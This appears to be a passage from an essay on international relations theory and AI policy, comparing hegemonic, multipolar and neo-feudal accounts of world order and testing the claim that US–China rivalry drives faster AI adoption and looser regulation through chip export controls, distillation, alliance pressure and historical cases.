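# World order and the pressure to adopt AI: hegemonic, multipolar and neo-feudal accounts compared

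## Three accounts of world order and the claim about AI rivalry

In international relations, world order means the distribution of power and authority across the world and the rules that go with it. Three accounts of the present order compete. On the hegemonic account, one state has far more power than the rest and sets most of the rules. On the multipolar account, three or more states of comparable power balance one another. On the neo-feudal account, authority overlaps, and private owners of essential infrastructure hold powers that only states once held.

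The three accounts bear on a claim that politicians often make, especially in the United States, that rivalry between states forces governments to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster and loosen the rules on it. The claim influences policy. In September 2026 the heads of six American AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord on AI regulation with President Donald Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry because he considers it critical for global competition.

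### States, sovereignty, anarchy and polarity

Under the *Montevideo Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among governments of the Americas, a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. France closely resembled a state by around 1300, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, because its kings held supremacy within fixed borders. A company can be richer than many governments and still not qualify as a state, because it has no population or territory of its own.

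Sovereignty is supreme authority within a territory. Authority is a right to command that others accept as legitimate, which is more than the power to coerce. The Netherlands gained uncontested sovereignty in the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648. A state can be sovereign over some matters and share control of others. Many members of the European Union, for example, run their own defence but govern trade and currency jointly, and the Union also makes AI law for them.

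Anarchy, in international relations, is the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. Pope Innocent X condemned the Westphalian treaties as null and void, but the settlement stood because no one above the states could undo it. Anarchy produces the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Leaders can also choose to preserve anarchy. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

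Polarity is the number of great powers that divide power among themselves. The Cold War, from 1947 to 1991, was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union as its poles. Scholars disagree about the present. John Mearsheimer saw a shift towards multipolarity in 2019. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States was still the only pole, though weaker than before, and Randall Schweller described an "unbalanced bipolarity" in a 2026 book. A state can be the only great power and still fail to get its way, which a count of poles does not show.

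### The three orders and a precedent for each

A hegemonic order needs both superior power and a say over the rules. The United States built such an order after the Second World War and led it without a peer after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The political scientist John Ikenberry attributes the order's durability to American restraint, because the United States tied itself to institutions that gave weaker states a voice. This account suggests that a secure leader has room to be cautious about AI, but a leader that thinks it is losing its position may behave very differently.

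The usual example of a peaceful multipolar order is the Concert of Europe, which ran from the end of the Napoleonic Wars to the Crimean War. Its great powers were rivals, but they met regularly to settle international and domestic questions. Their cooperation counts against the prediction people most often draw from the multipolar account, that several competing states must always race.

The term "neo-feudal" refers to medieval Europe, where many authorities had some legal warrant and very few had supremacy. Even Charles V, who in the early sixteenth century ruled Castile, Aragon and the Netherlands and was Holy Roman Emperor, could not override the prerogatives of princes and nobles inside the Empire, and the Catholic Church had worldly powers of its own. The comparison with today is loose, because Charles's princes held their powers by legal title, whereas a modern company's leverage comes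 from owning a chokepoint, meaning a supply or service that few actors control and many need. If the neo-feudal account is right, competition between companies may set the pace of AI more than competition between states does.

### Inventing, adopting and regulating AI

People who talk about an "AI race" usually mean at least three activities. Inventing frontier AI means building the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which takes large amounts of compute: chips, data centres and electricity. Adopting AI means using such systems in government, the economy or the armed forces. Regulating AI means placing limits on how companies develop it or how anyone uses it, and regulatory restraint, in this sense, is the presence of such limits. (The phrase can also mean a regulator's reluctance to act, which is nearly the opposite.)

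A state can lead in one area of AI and lag in another. Heather West, who heads the technology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the world politics news outlet GZERO that the United States is ahead in building the most capable model, China in getting its models used around the world, and Europe in writing rules. She said Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones, but cheaper and about as effective for most tasks. If she is right, a government that fears China's reach in foreign markets gains little from a more advanced model when customers there find it too expensive or fear losing access to it.

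Politicians tend to conflate the three. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* summarises Senator Ted Cruz's case, which links winning the race with China to the growth and deployment of American AI and to a bill that would let developers test and deploy products free of outdated regulations. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued against two different policies within two days. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 13 September 2026 he warned that China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI development. On 15 September he argued against a moratorium. A moratorium stops work, while a duty to report accidents or admit an auditor may hardly slow it, so evidence about the burden of one is of little use in judging the burden of the other.

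### The claim as a chain

The claim becomes testable once its steps stand apart. It has four links:

1. A rival's progress raises the perceived cost of falling behind.
2. Leaders believe that faster deployment lowers that cost.
3. Leaders believe that rules slow deployment.
4. Leaders therefore deploy faster and loosen the rules.

Johnson made the claim when he said of a moratorium that "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, disputes it in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writing that "'but China' is less of a capability problem than a psychological one".

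Qian accepts that the fear is real but doubts that it follows the rival's actual progress. Trump has voiced the fear, saying that failure to "win AI" would leave the country in a very bad position, a remark that Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, placed under the main argument against regulation. Evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet talk of China catching up has continued. Some of that talk rests on China generating about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that advanced chips, which China lacks, are the tighter limit. Other people cite researchers returning from America, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington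 how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, the pressure to hurry does not ease when the rival falls back, and it is hard to attribute that pressure to the rival's progress.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a more careful version of the argument that speed lowers the danger. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, because beyond that the others would pull ahead. Rivalry then limits caution but doesn't rule it out. How far democracies can slow down depends on where the follower's progress comes from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind, and thirteen or fourteen if it could not learn from American advances. The estimate is based on compute. Leading American laboratories have roughly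 sixteen times as much as Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, may win back about 6.5 of those months.

If American companies held each new model back for six extra months of safety tests, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for material to copy, so the gap between them might barely change. This estimate rests on scarce evidence, as its author acknowledges. The effect would also weaken if copying became harder, because a rival that cannot copy the leader is not slowed when the leader delays, though that rival also starts from further behind. Anthropic reports early signs that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent.

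Cruz is explicit in his belief that rules slow deployment. He presents his bill as a remedy where outdated federal regulations may hinder adoption, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. That claim about particular old rules is modest and plausible, but it does not automatically extend to safety duties on new models. Johnson's position is odder, because he said that companies can regulate themselves and should slow down if they want to. A slowdown that companies choose would lose the country as many months as one that Congress orders, so either the lost months matter less than he suggested or he objects to government compulsion, whatever China does.

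The last link joins two results that can occur separately, since a government can deploy AI faster under unchanged rules, or loosen rules without increasing AI use. "Loosen" is also ambiguous. Repealing a rule, postponing it and declining to write a new one all leave less restraint than there might have been, but legislatures decline to write laws for many reasons. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described the US Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation, and such deadlock can persist without a foreign rival. If rivalry does drive the loosening, and each competitor weakens a protection because the others might, the result is a race to the bottom that leaves all of them worse off.

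Two of the links describe beliefs, and a false belief can still move a government. Evidence that a country loses little by slowing down therefore undermines the claim as a justification, but not as an explanation of what leaders did. The word "forces" blurs the two. Critics such as Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, mostly attack the justification, arguing that sacrificing rules for speed fails even as a security policy. Whether rivalry changed policy is a historical question.

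### An invented case

Suppose two neighbouring states, Norland and Sudland, distrust each other, and Sudland announces an AI system that helps its air defences tell aircraft from drones. Norland's cabinet is alarmed and wants a similar system soon. Some ministers propose dropping the mandatory safety test. The defence ministry reports that its last comparable project took 30 months, two for the safety test and 28 for cleaning radar data, training crews and connecting old equipment. Skipping the test would have saved two months. The ministry thinks that twice as many engineers would finish the other work in 16 months, for a total of 18 with the test. The cabinet hires the engineers and keeps the test.

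Three of the four links held at least in part. Sudland's progress frightened Norland, Norland believed that speed would help, and it deployed faster. The remaining link, the belief that rules slow deployment, failed, so the rules survived. An observer who looked only at the speed of adoption would conclude that rivalry had the effect the claim predicts. Without the ministry's report, the cabinet might well have scrapped the test to save two months, and rivalry would have been a cause of a bad decision.

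### Four checks

The first check is whether policy changed when rivalry changed. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that shocked American opinion, and Qian thinks many people still feel that shock. If a government relaxed a rule before the release, it cannot have been responding to the release, although it may have been responding to something it expected. Timing is harder to interpret when a new government takes office around the same time as a rival's advance, because either event could explain the change in policy.

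Checking exposure means testing whether the states most threatened change most. A researcher has to define "threat" in advance, or any result could be made to fit. Europe trails both the United States and China in frontier models, so if lagging were the only threat that mattered, Europe should be the quickest to drop its rules. Yet West describes it as the place that most wants to write them. But Europe's relations with China differ from America's, and a military rivalry may put more pressure on a state than a commercial one. The check can also mislead in the other direction, when a small state with no AI rival of its own loosens its rules because a powerful ally asked it to.

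A third check is to look at the reasons officials give in public and in private. Public reasons are weak evidence, since a minister who wants lighter rules for the sake of growth has every incentive to mention China. According to AP, Trump sees the AI industry as both critical for global competition and an engine of the American stock market. Private memos and minutes are better evidence because their writers had less of an audience to persuade, but few are available, and fewer still from China. Abiri notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars must infer intent from public messages and successive revisions of the rules. Governments' conduct can also help show their motives. In KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*, the former senator Mitt Romney complained that his country had skipped safeguards to stay ahead of China while selling China the chips it would need to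 get ahead. If he is right about the chips, fear of China was at best one reason among several for skipping the safeguards.

The last test is reversal, or whether restraint returns while rivalry persists. If a government tightens its rules without any agreement while its rival is as strong as ever, this directly contradicts the claim that rivalry makes lax rules unavoidable. The claim does allow two rivals to limit themselves together, because neither then fears that the other will run ahead. In November 2026 Trump said that he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China, KSL reported, without specifying what they were. They are only a statement of intent until someone writes them into rules that bind a company or an agency, and even then they would be restraint by agreement, which the claim allows.

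## If one state dominates: what the hegemonic account predicts for AI

Hegemonic stability theory holds that an open and orderly international system needs one dominant state to maintain it. The best-known version comes from a 1973 book about the Great Depression by the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Gilpin published a wider theory of how dominant states rise, pay for their position and lose it. Neither wrote about AI, so predictions about AI have to start from their explanations of why a dominant state accepts the costs of leading and why it stops.

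### Why a leader pays

Kindleberger's main case was the banking crisis of 1931. It began in Vienna and spread to Berlin, London and New York, partly because German banks held deposits in Vienna and London's merchant banks had lent to Germany. In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) explained why nobody lent enough to stop the panic. The Bank for International Settlements, a new bank for central banks, tried to raise rescue loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France did not yet see the problem as theirs.

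From this Kindleberger derived a leader's duties in a slump, which Eichengreen and DeLong quote from his 1973 book in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*. A leader keeps its market open to goods that other countries are desperate to sell, goes on making long-term loans when private lenders stop, and lends cash in a panic. Kindleberger wrote that "in 1929, the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." The United States instead raised its tariffs in 1930, and more than forty countries retaliated.

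Small states do not do this work themselves because stability is a public good. A country benefits from it whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to free-ride, or leave the work to others. *Hegemonic stability theory*, a later assessment, quotes Kindleberger's conclusion that the world economy needs "one stabilizer".

Suppose a public good costs 30 to supply and is worth 100 to the world. A leader that receives half the benefit gains 50, so it will pay the whole 30 itself. Ten smaller states that receive 5 each also gain 50 in total, but none will spend 30 to get 5. If the leader's benefit later falls to 25, it stops supplying the good because it would lose 5, even though the good is still worth 100 to the world.

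Gilpin (1981) argues in *War and Change in World Politics* that Britain and then the United States enforced the rules of free trade and supplied the main currency because it was profitable. Other states went along partly because they benefited and partly because the leader imposed its will. The rules of a hegemonic order therefore tend to suit the hegemon, even when everyone gains from them.

Some critics deny that the goods leaders supply are public goods. According to Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, they also attacked the theory's other assumptions and concluded that hegemony may even harm an open world economy, though she thinks they overstate their case. The dispute matters for AI because some AI goods are close to public goods and others are not. Any government can read the published results of a safety test, but a chip maker can refuse to sell its chips.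 A state that controls the supply of chips can therefore reward and punish in a way that a state providing general financial stability cannot.

### How a leader loses its margin

Dominance gets more expensive over time. Gilpin cites an estimate that in the 1860s Britain policed a worldwide empire on less than £30 million a year, which after adjusting for inflation was one or two per cent of average American military spending in the 1950s and early 1960s. The leader's techniques also spread. Latecomers can adopt proven methods without paying for the research behind them, and their costs are often lower. Gilpin thought that a state could slow this spread but not prevent it, whether the technology was the electronic computer or Greek fire, a secret Byzantine incendiary weapon. But the spread depends on a society's capacity to learn and, in modern times, on an advanced economic and scientific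 base, which China has and many other states do not.

A leader in this position can try to find more resources through taxes, tribute from other states or, best of all, innovation. It can also cut its costs. Gilpin's ways of doing this include a preventive war against the challenger, expansion to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, and retrenchment, which means giving up commitments, sharing burdens with allies or making concessions to the rising state. Leaders who thought they had to fight or decline have mostly fought. But Britain made concessions to the rising United States in the decades before the First World War and ended a century of hostility.

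In Gilpin's theory, a leader with a shrinking margin may become reckless, but it may also bargain with its challenger. Such retrenchment is also risky, because allies who sense weakness look for the best deal they can get elsewhere.

### Keohane's reply

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepted that American power had been important, perhaps crucial, in creating the economic institutions of the post-war world, but denied that they had to decay as that power declined, because institutions are easier to maintain than to create. He called them international regimes, meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in an area such as trade. He also distinguished cooperation, which happens only where governments' policies conflict or might conflict, from harmony, which leaves them nothing to negotiate.

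Keohane explained what regimes are for with an example from the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off. Coase's bargain requires clear legal liability, full information and costless negotiation. Governments lack all three when they deal with one another, so they set up regimes to partly supply them.

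The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, worked this way by giving governments a place to meet and rules they did not have to renegotiate for every tariff. It also discouraged cheating, because a discriminatory tariff became a violation of GATT, which justified retaliation and affected many other issues. In the invented example, suppose a second state also gains 25 from the arrangement. If it and the old leader split the cost, each pays 15 and gains 25. Neither will pay without some assurance that the other will, and a regime can supply that assurance. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2015) described his earlier argument as an answer to those who expected the collapse of American hegemony to bring a new era of conflict.

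His reply is weaker for AI than for trade, because AI has no equivalent of GATT to maintain. Governments would have to create one, which is harder, though they have made a small start. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in late September 2026 to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. A dialogue is not binding, but it could make the next agreement easier to reach, perhaps on the hotline that some security specialists want, so that one government could warn the other of an attack by a rogue AI.

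### What follows for AI

A secure leader can show restraint because, on Amodei's reasoning, it can slow down by as much as its lead without being overtaken. It also has reason to write common rules, since its companies would otherwise face different rules in every market, and it gains most from preventing accidents in an industry it dominates. But the theory shows only that a secure leader can do these things, and it may not, just as the United States could have led in 1929 but did not.

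As the leader's margin shrinks, it has less room to slow down, and the challenger gets more of the benefits of common rules. The leader then has reason to drop its own safety duties and deny the challenger chips and models. It also has reason to press allies to do the same, because strict rules in their markets slow the leader's companies and lax export controls there let the challenger get around the leader's. Technology denial is not on Gilpin's list, but it resembles the preventive option because it aims to weaken the challenger, though without a war.

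Followers adopt the leader's systems because building their own costs more. They then depend on the leader for chips, updates and access, and the leader can threaten to cut them off. A follower that takes the threat seriously may start to pay for alternatives, even if they are worse.

### Denying China chips and models

The United States began restricting exports of its most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that in key technologies it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. The country had to keep as large a lead as possible. In October 2023 the government barred the slightly weaker chips that the American company Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to get under the first limits. In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, it issued a rule that capped chip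 sales to most of the world, exempted 18 close partners and required licences to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

Trump's administration cancelled that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In April it had blocked sales to China of another weakened Nvidia chip, the H20, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

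Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His argument fits the hegemonic account as well as Sullivan's does. If denying chips and selling them both count as a leader protecting its position, chip policy cannot test the account. It can test the narrower prediction that the leader restricts chips more tightly as its lead shrinks. The relaxation of 2025 counts against that prediction, because it came months after DeepSeek's model had convinced many Americans that China was catching up. Nvidia's interest in its Chinese sales is one obvious alternative explanation for the relaxation.

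The evidence on leakage supports Gilpin more. The Straits Times reports that American prosecutors have charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server company Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, that almost matched the leading American ones, and a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. Beijing rejects the allegations. Congress is considering a bill against this kind of remote access.

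These are accusations, and controls that leak can still slow a rival. American laboratories' sixteenfold advantage in compute is consistent with the controls working, although heavy spending by American companies would have produced part of that gap anyway.

China's access to AI models is harder to restrict than its access to chips. The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's AI unit, of large-scale distillation of American models, an accusation China calls unfounded. Distillation trains one model on another's answers and doesn't require its weights, so controls on exporting weights don't stop it. Much of the restriction has come from American companies rather than the government. OpenAI cut off access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred firms with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. The hegemonic account is about states,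 so it explains these decisions only if Washington was behind them.

Gilpin judged that denial fails in the long term, but it may still delay a challenger, and the value of that delay depends on how AI develops. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, raises the possibility that advanced models will speed up the development of their successors, which could widen the gap between leaders and followers. A year's delay might then be decisive. If progress stays gradual, a year matters much less, and the challenger may use it to learn to do without American suppliers.

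### Exporting American AI and pressing allies

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips and data systems to models and applications. His administration argued in its AI plan, issued the same day, that if the United States did not meet foreign demand, other countries would turn to its rivals. The policy applies the hegemonic account's prediction that followers who buy the whole system will depend on the seller.

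Yet only six months earlier, the government had tried to ration chips to most of the same countries. The American lead cannot have changed enough in that time to explain the switch, but the president had changed. Both policies kept the United States at the centre of the supply, but the earlier one treated foreign buyers mainly as a leakage risk, while the later one treated them as customers to win before China did.

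The United States has also pressed its allies on regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also complained about the cost of European digital rules to American companies and cautioned governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China, France and India signed. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. He took the same position in Shenzhen in November 2026, when he spoke against "globalist regulation".

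Kindleberger would hardly call this leadership, since it offers allies products and asks them for fewer rules. It is much closer to Gilpin's account, in which hegemons write rules that profit them. But a completely secure leader with the same companies would have the same commercial reason to object to European law, so the pressure alone is poor evidence that rivalry with China caused it. The choice of targets would be better evidence, because a government worried mainly about China should press hardest where Chinese systems are gaining ground, and one worried mainly about sales where the rules cost American firms most. Vance's complaints about Europe fit the commercial explanation better, although his warning about authoritarian partners fits rivalry with China.

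### The defence, and the objection that it drives customers away

Segal defends the domestic half of this strategy. He describes the AI world as bipolar, with the United States well ahead of China in notable models and computing clusters. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal argues that if companies do most of the inventing, Washington should build strong relations with them and keep regulation friendly to innovation, and the country will probably keep its lead.

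His argument does not extend to chip controls or pressure on allies, but his warning applies to both. He writes that if Washington oversteps or politicises its relations with AI companies, foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology and adopt less of it. His example is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A foreign ministry choosing a supplier could reasonably ask whether its own contract would survive a similar dispute, and Trump's threat to withhold chips over digital rules gives it another reason to ask.

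Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks doubts like these could fragment the AI industry, leaving no one or two states dominant. It finds that governments increasingly see reliance on foreign AI as a vulnerability and are looking for trusted alternatives or building their own, even if these cost more or use less mature technology. Its paper attributes this to a deteriorating security order in general and does not single out American export controls. It calls its projections speculative.

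China offers more direct evidence. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips, including the H20, which Washington had just cleared for sale. After three years of US export controls, Beijing apparently considered depending on an American supplier riskier than using inferior chips. This undercuts both Lutnick's plan and Sullivan's, because a rival that has lost its supply may refuse to depend on the same supplier again.

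Smaller states have fewer choices. Segal doubts that most of them can achieve "AI sovereignty", a state's control over its own chips, data centres and models, because frontier models need so much energy, compute and money. He may be right about frontier models. Smaller states could end their dependence on the United States by switching to cheaper Chinese models that are nearly as good, but this would only change their supplier, not give them sovereignty.

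### What would count against the account

The account links a leader's restraint to its margin, so the clearest evidence against it would be a period in which the two moved independently. It predicts that a leader that feels its margin shrinking will deny rivals more technology and restrain itself less. US policy under Biden and Trump fits this poorly, because denial and restraint moved in the same direction. In October 2023 Biden tightened the chip controls and ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office and later relaxed the chip controls. Perhaps Biden felt secure enough for safety rules and Trump did not, but then it is hard to explain why Biden tightened the chip controls.

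Another test is whether a group of states can agree on common AI rules that the United States opposes. If companies obeyed such rules for years, Kindleberger's claim that order requires a single stabiliser would fail for AI, and Keohane's more hopeful view would gain support.

The most demanding test of the hegemonic account is whether other states accept American rules as well as American technology. If governments go on buying American chips and models but keep laws that Washington has threatened to punish, the United States would dominate a market without the influence over the rules that a hegemonic order needs.

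## If several states compete: what the multipolar account predicts for AI

While the hegemonic account explains AI policy by the position of the leading state, the multipolar account explains it by the pressure several states put on one another. Its best-known source is *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. The book founded neorealism, a school that explains what states do mainly by the situation they share and much less by their leaders or forms of government.

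### Waltz on competition and imitation

Waltz argued that each state has to look after itself because no authority above states will protect them. He compared states to firms in a market. Even a firm that doesn't care about efficiency will lose customers if its rivals find a cheaper method and it doesn't. States that fall behind lose influence, sometimes territory and occasionally their independence.

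Competing governments copy whatever seems to have made others succeed. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other European powers copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in advance. Chile hired a German officer in 1885 to reform its military training. Waltz expected competitors to become more alike over time, partly because they copy one another and partly because those that fail to do so decline.

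A state that copies the leader must first judge why the leader succeeded. A government that thinks America leads in AI because of its capital and chips will spend on data centres, and only a government that credits light regulation has a reason to copy it. Waltz's argument therefore gives more support to the idea that rivalry speeds up adoption than to the idea that it loosens rules.

### Two centuries of technology

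Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tests a version of this argument on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and the industries that a new technology threatens lobby governments to block it. In the paper's model, a government decides how much to support a technology while supporters and opponents try to influence its decision. The government also knows it may get into a dispute with another state, which better technology would help it win.

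Technology matters most in disputes between near-equals, because a much weaker state backs down. Suppose two states stand their ground only if their strengths differ by less than 0.2. If rivals' strengths are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a state of average strength is closely matched in a fifth of its disputes. If the range narrows to −0.5 to 0.5, that share rises to two-fifths. The closer states are in strength, the more reason a government has to overrule the industries that oppose a new technology.

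Milner and Solstad measured the concentration of power with a standard index based on each state's share of the world's population, military resources, steel output and energy use. For *n* states with shares π, the index is √[(Σπ² − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*)]. It is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. In a world of ten states, the index is 0.6 if one state holds 64 per cent of the resources and the others hold 4 per cent each. It is 0.5 if two states hold 40 per cent each and the others hold 2.5 per cent each, and 0.2 if five states hold 16 per cent each and the others hold 4 per cent each. On this measure, a two-power world is much closer to a hegemonic world than to a multipolar one.

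Between 1820 and 2008, across nearly 160 countries, technology spread faster when power was less concentrated. A typical fall in the index of concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use per person from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The link was about 20 per cent stronger when the analysis left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

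These results support Waltz, but two centuries contain only a few large shifts in power, and much else changed at the same time. When Milner and Solstad accounted for the spread of democracy in their worldwide yearly figures, the estimated effect shrank by about a third. The data also end before modern AI and cover only physical technology, such as telephones. Most importantly, Milner and Solstad measured how much countries used technologies, not how strictly they regulated them. They count prohibitive safety standards among the barriers that a worried government might remove, but acknowledge that they would need finer data to link government choices to the balance of power.

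The one detailed case is Sweden, whose parliament rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament approved large public investment, which supporters compared to building fortifications. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. Sweden responded to insecurity by spending money and giving the state more control over construction, not by removing safety rules.

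### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, explained why the security dilemma varies in strength even though anarchy does not. Its strength depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The dilemma is most dangerous when attack is easier and the preparations look alike, because even a peaceful state must then prepare in ways that frighten its neighbours. It is least dangerous when defence is easier and the preparations look different. If attack is easier but the preparations look different, a peaceful state can still show its intentions. If defence is easier but the preparations look alike, states can arm without threatening each other much.

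Charles Glaser notes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the dilemma gives a rational basis to the "spiral model", in which states seeking only security provoke one another into competition. The model fits some uses of AI better than others. Software that finds flaws in computer networks helps its owner repair them but also helps intruders exploit them, so a rival cannot tell from the software alone what its owner plans. A system that warns of incoming drones is easier to recognise as defensive. The multipolar account therefore predicts more pressure to adopt AI for hacking than for processing tax returns, even if both use the same underlying AI model.

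### Two powers or many

Waltz thought, and Mearsheimer agrees, that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each of the two knows who its rival is, watches it closely and responds quickly, and neither can rely on an ally to make up for a large shift in power. In a multipolar world, a state may miss a threat or leave others to deal with it. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that multipolarity is more stable. Two powers form only one pair, while five form ten, so in a multipolar world each power has less attention for any single rival and more potential partners. Dale Copeland thinks bipolarity becomes dangerous when one side starts to decline, while Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that polarity has only a weak statistical link with war.

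The dispute is about war, but it also matters for AI. In a two-power race, each leader treats the other's progress as its own loss, while countries far behind may see little point in spending to catch up. With five comparable powers, more governments would feel the pressure, though each might react less sharply to any one rival's new model. The claim that rivalry forces states in general to hurry therefore depends on there being many powers, because with only two it applies mainly to them.

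Brooks and Wohlforth do not think today's world is multipolar. They see the United States as safely above China and far above everyone else, and they think no alliance or military build-up could close the gap. Mearsheimer thinks the world is multipolar because he counts any state with enough military strength to put up a serious fight against the strongest one as a great power, and he includes both China and Russia. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how close a state must come to the leader to count as a pole.

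Neither count applies directly to AI. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal but no company near the AI frontier, so Mearsheimer's third pole is missing from the AI race. In the *TIME* essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) describes the competition as bipolar and argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test the technology or how governments control it. He is probably right about frontier AI. But countries that cannot build the best models can still choose whose models to buy, and the multipolar account is most informative about these countries.

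### Predictions for AI

The account predicts that rivals will copy the leader, including by making what it refuses to sell. China is doing this with chips. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Nvidia said in its annual report that it had been effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that its absence had helped competitors attract more customers and developers. In July 2026, China's Huawei showed a system that links many chips to train large models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in blaming its exclusion for competitors' gains, but Huawei's product is what Waltz would expect.

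The multipolar account predicts that as more states become capable rivals, more governments will hurry to adopt AI. It also predicts that middle powers, which are influential but cannot match the leaders, will hedge so that no single state can cut them off. They can do this by dealing with several suppliers or by paying for some domestic capacity, which governments often call "sovereign AI". Having more suppliers also lets a middle power bargain better.

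The multipolar account predicts that states will hold back on AI only if their rivals do too and each side can check the other. Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when being cheated does them little harm and when they expect others to cooperate, and inspection helps with both. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both hold back a dangerous system and 1 a year if neither does. A state that secretly breaks the agreement gains 4 a year, and the other gets nothing. Over three years, honest restraint is worth 9. Cheating is worth 12 if nobody notices, but only 6 if the other state notices after a year and stops holding back. Formal models of AI races add the risk of accidents, which changes these totals.

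Checking compliance also gets harder as the number of powers grows. Two states need one mutual inspection arrangement, but five need ten if each insists on inspecting all the others. A shared inspectorate could avoid this, but the states would have to trust it. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show what a data centre is training. The account therefore suggests that two AI leaders could agree on limits more easily than five, provided they solve the inspection problem.

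### Two middle powers: the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan

The United Arab Emirates began by working with both the United States and China. In 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, a language model that anyone could download. G42, a state-linked AI company, used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese firms, which worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. In May 2025, during Trump's visit, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

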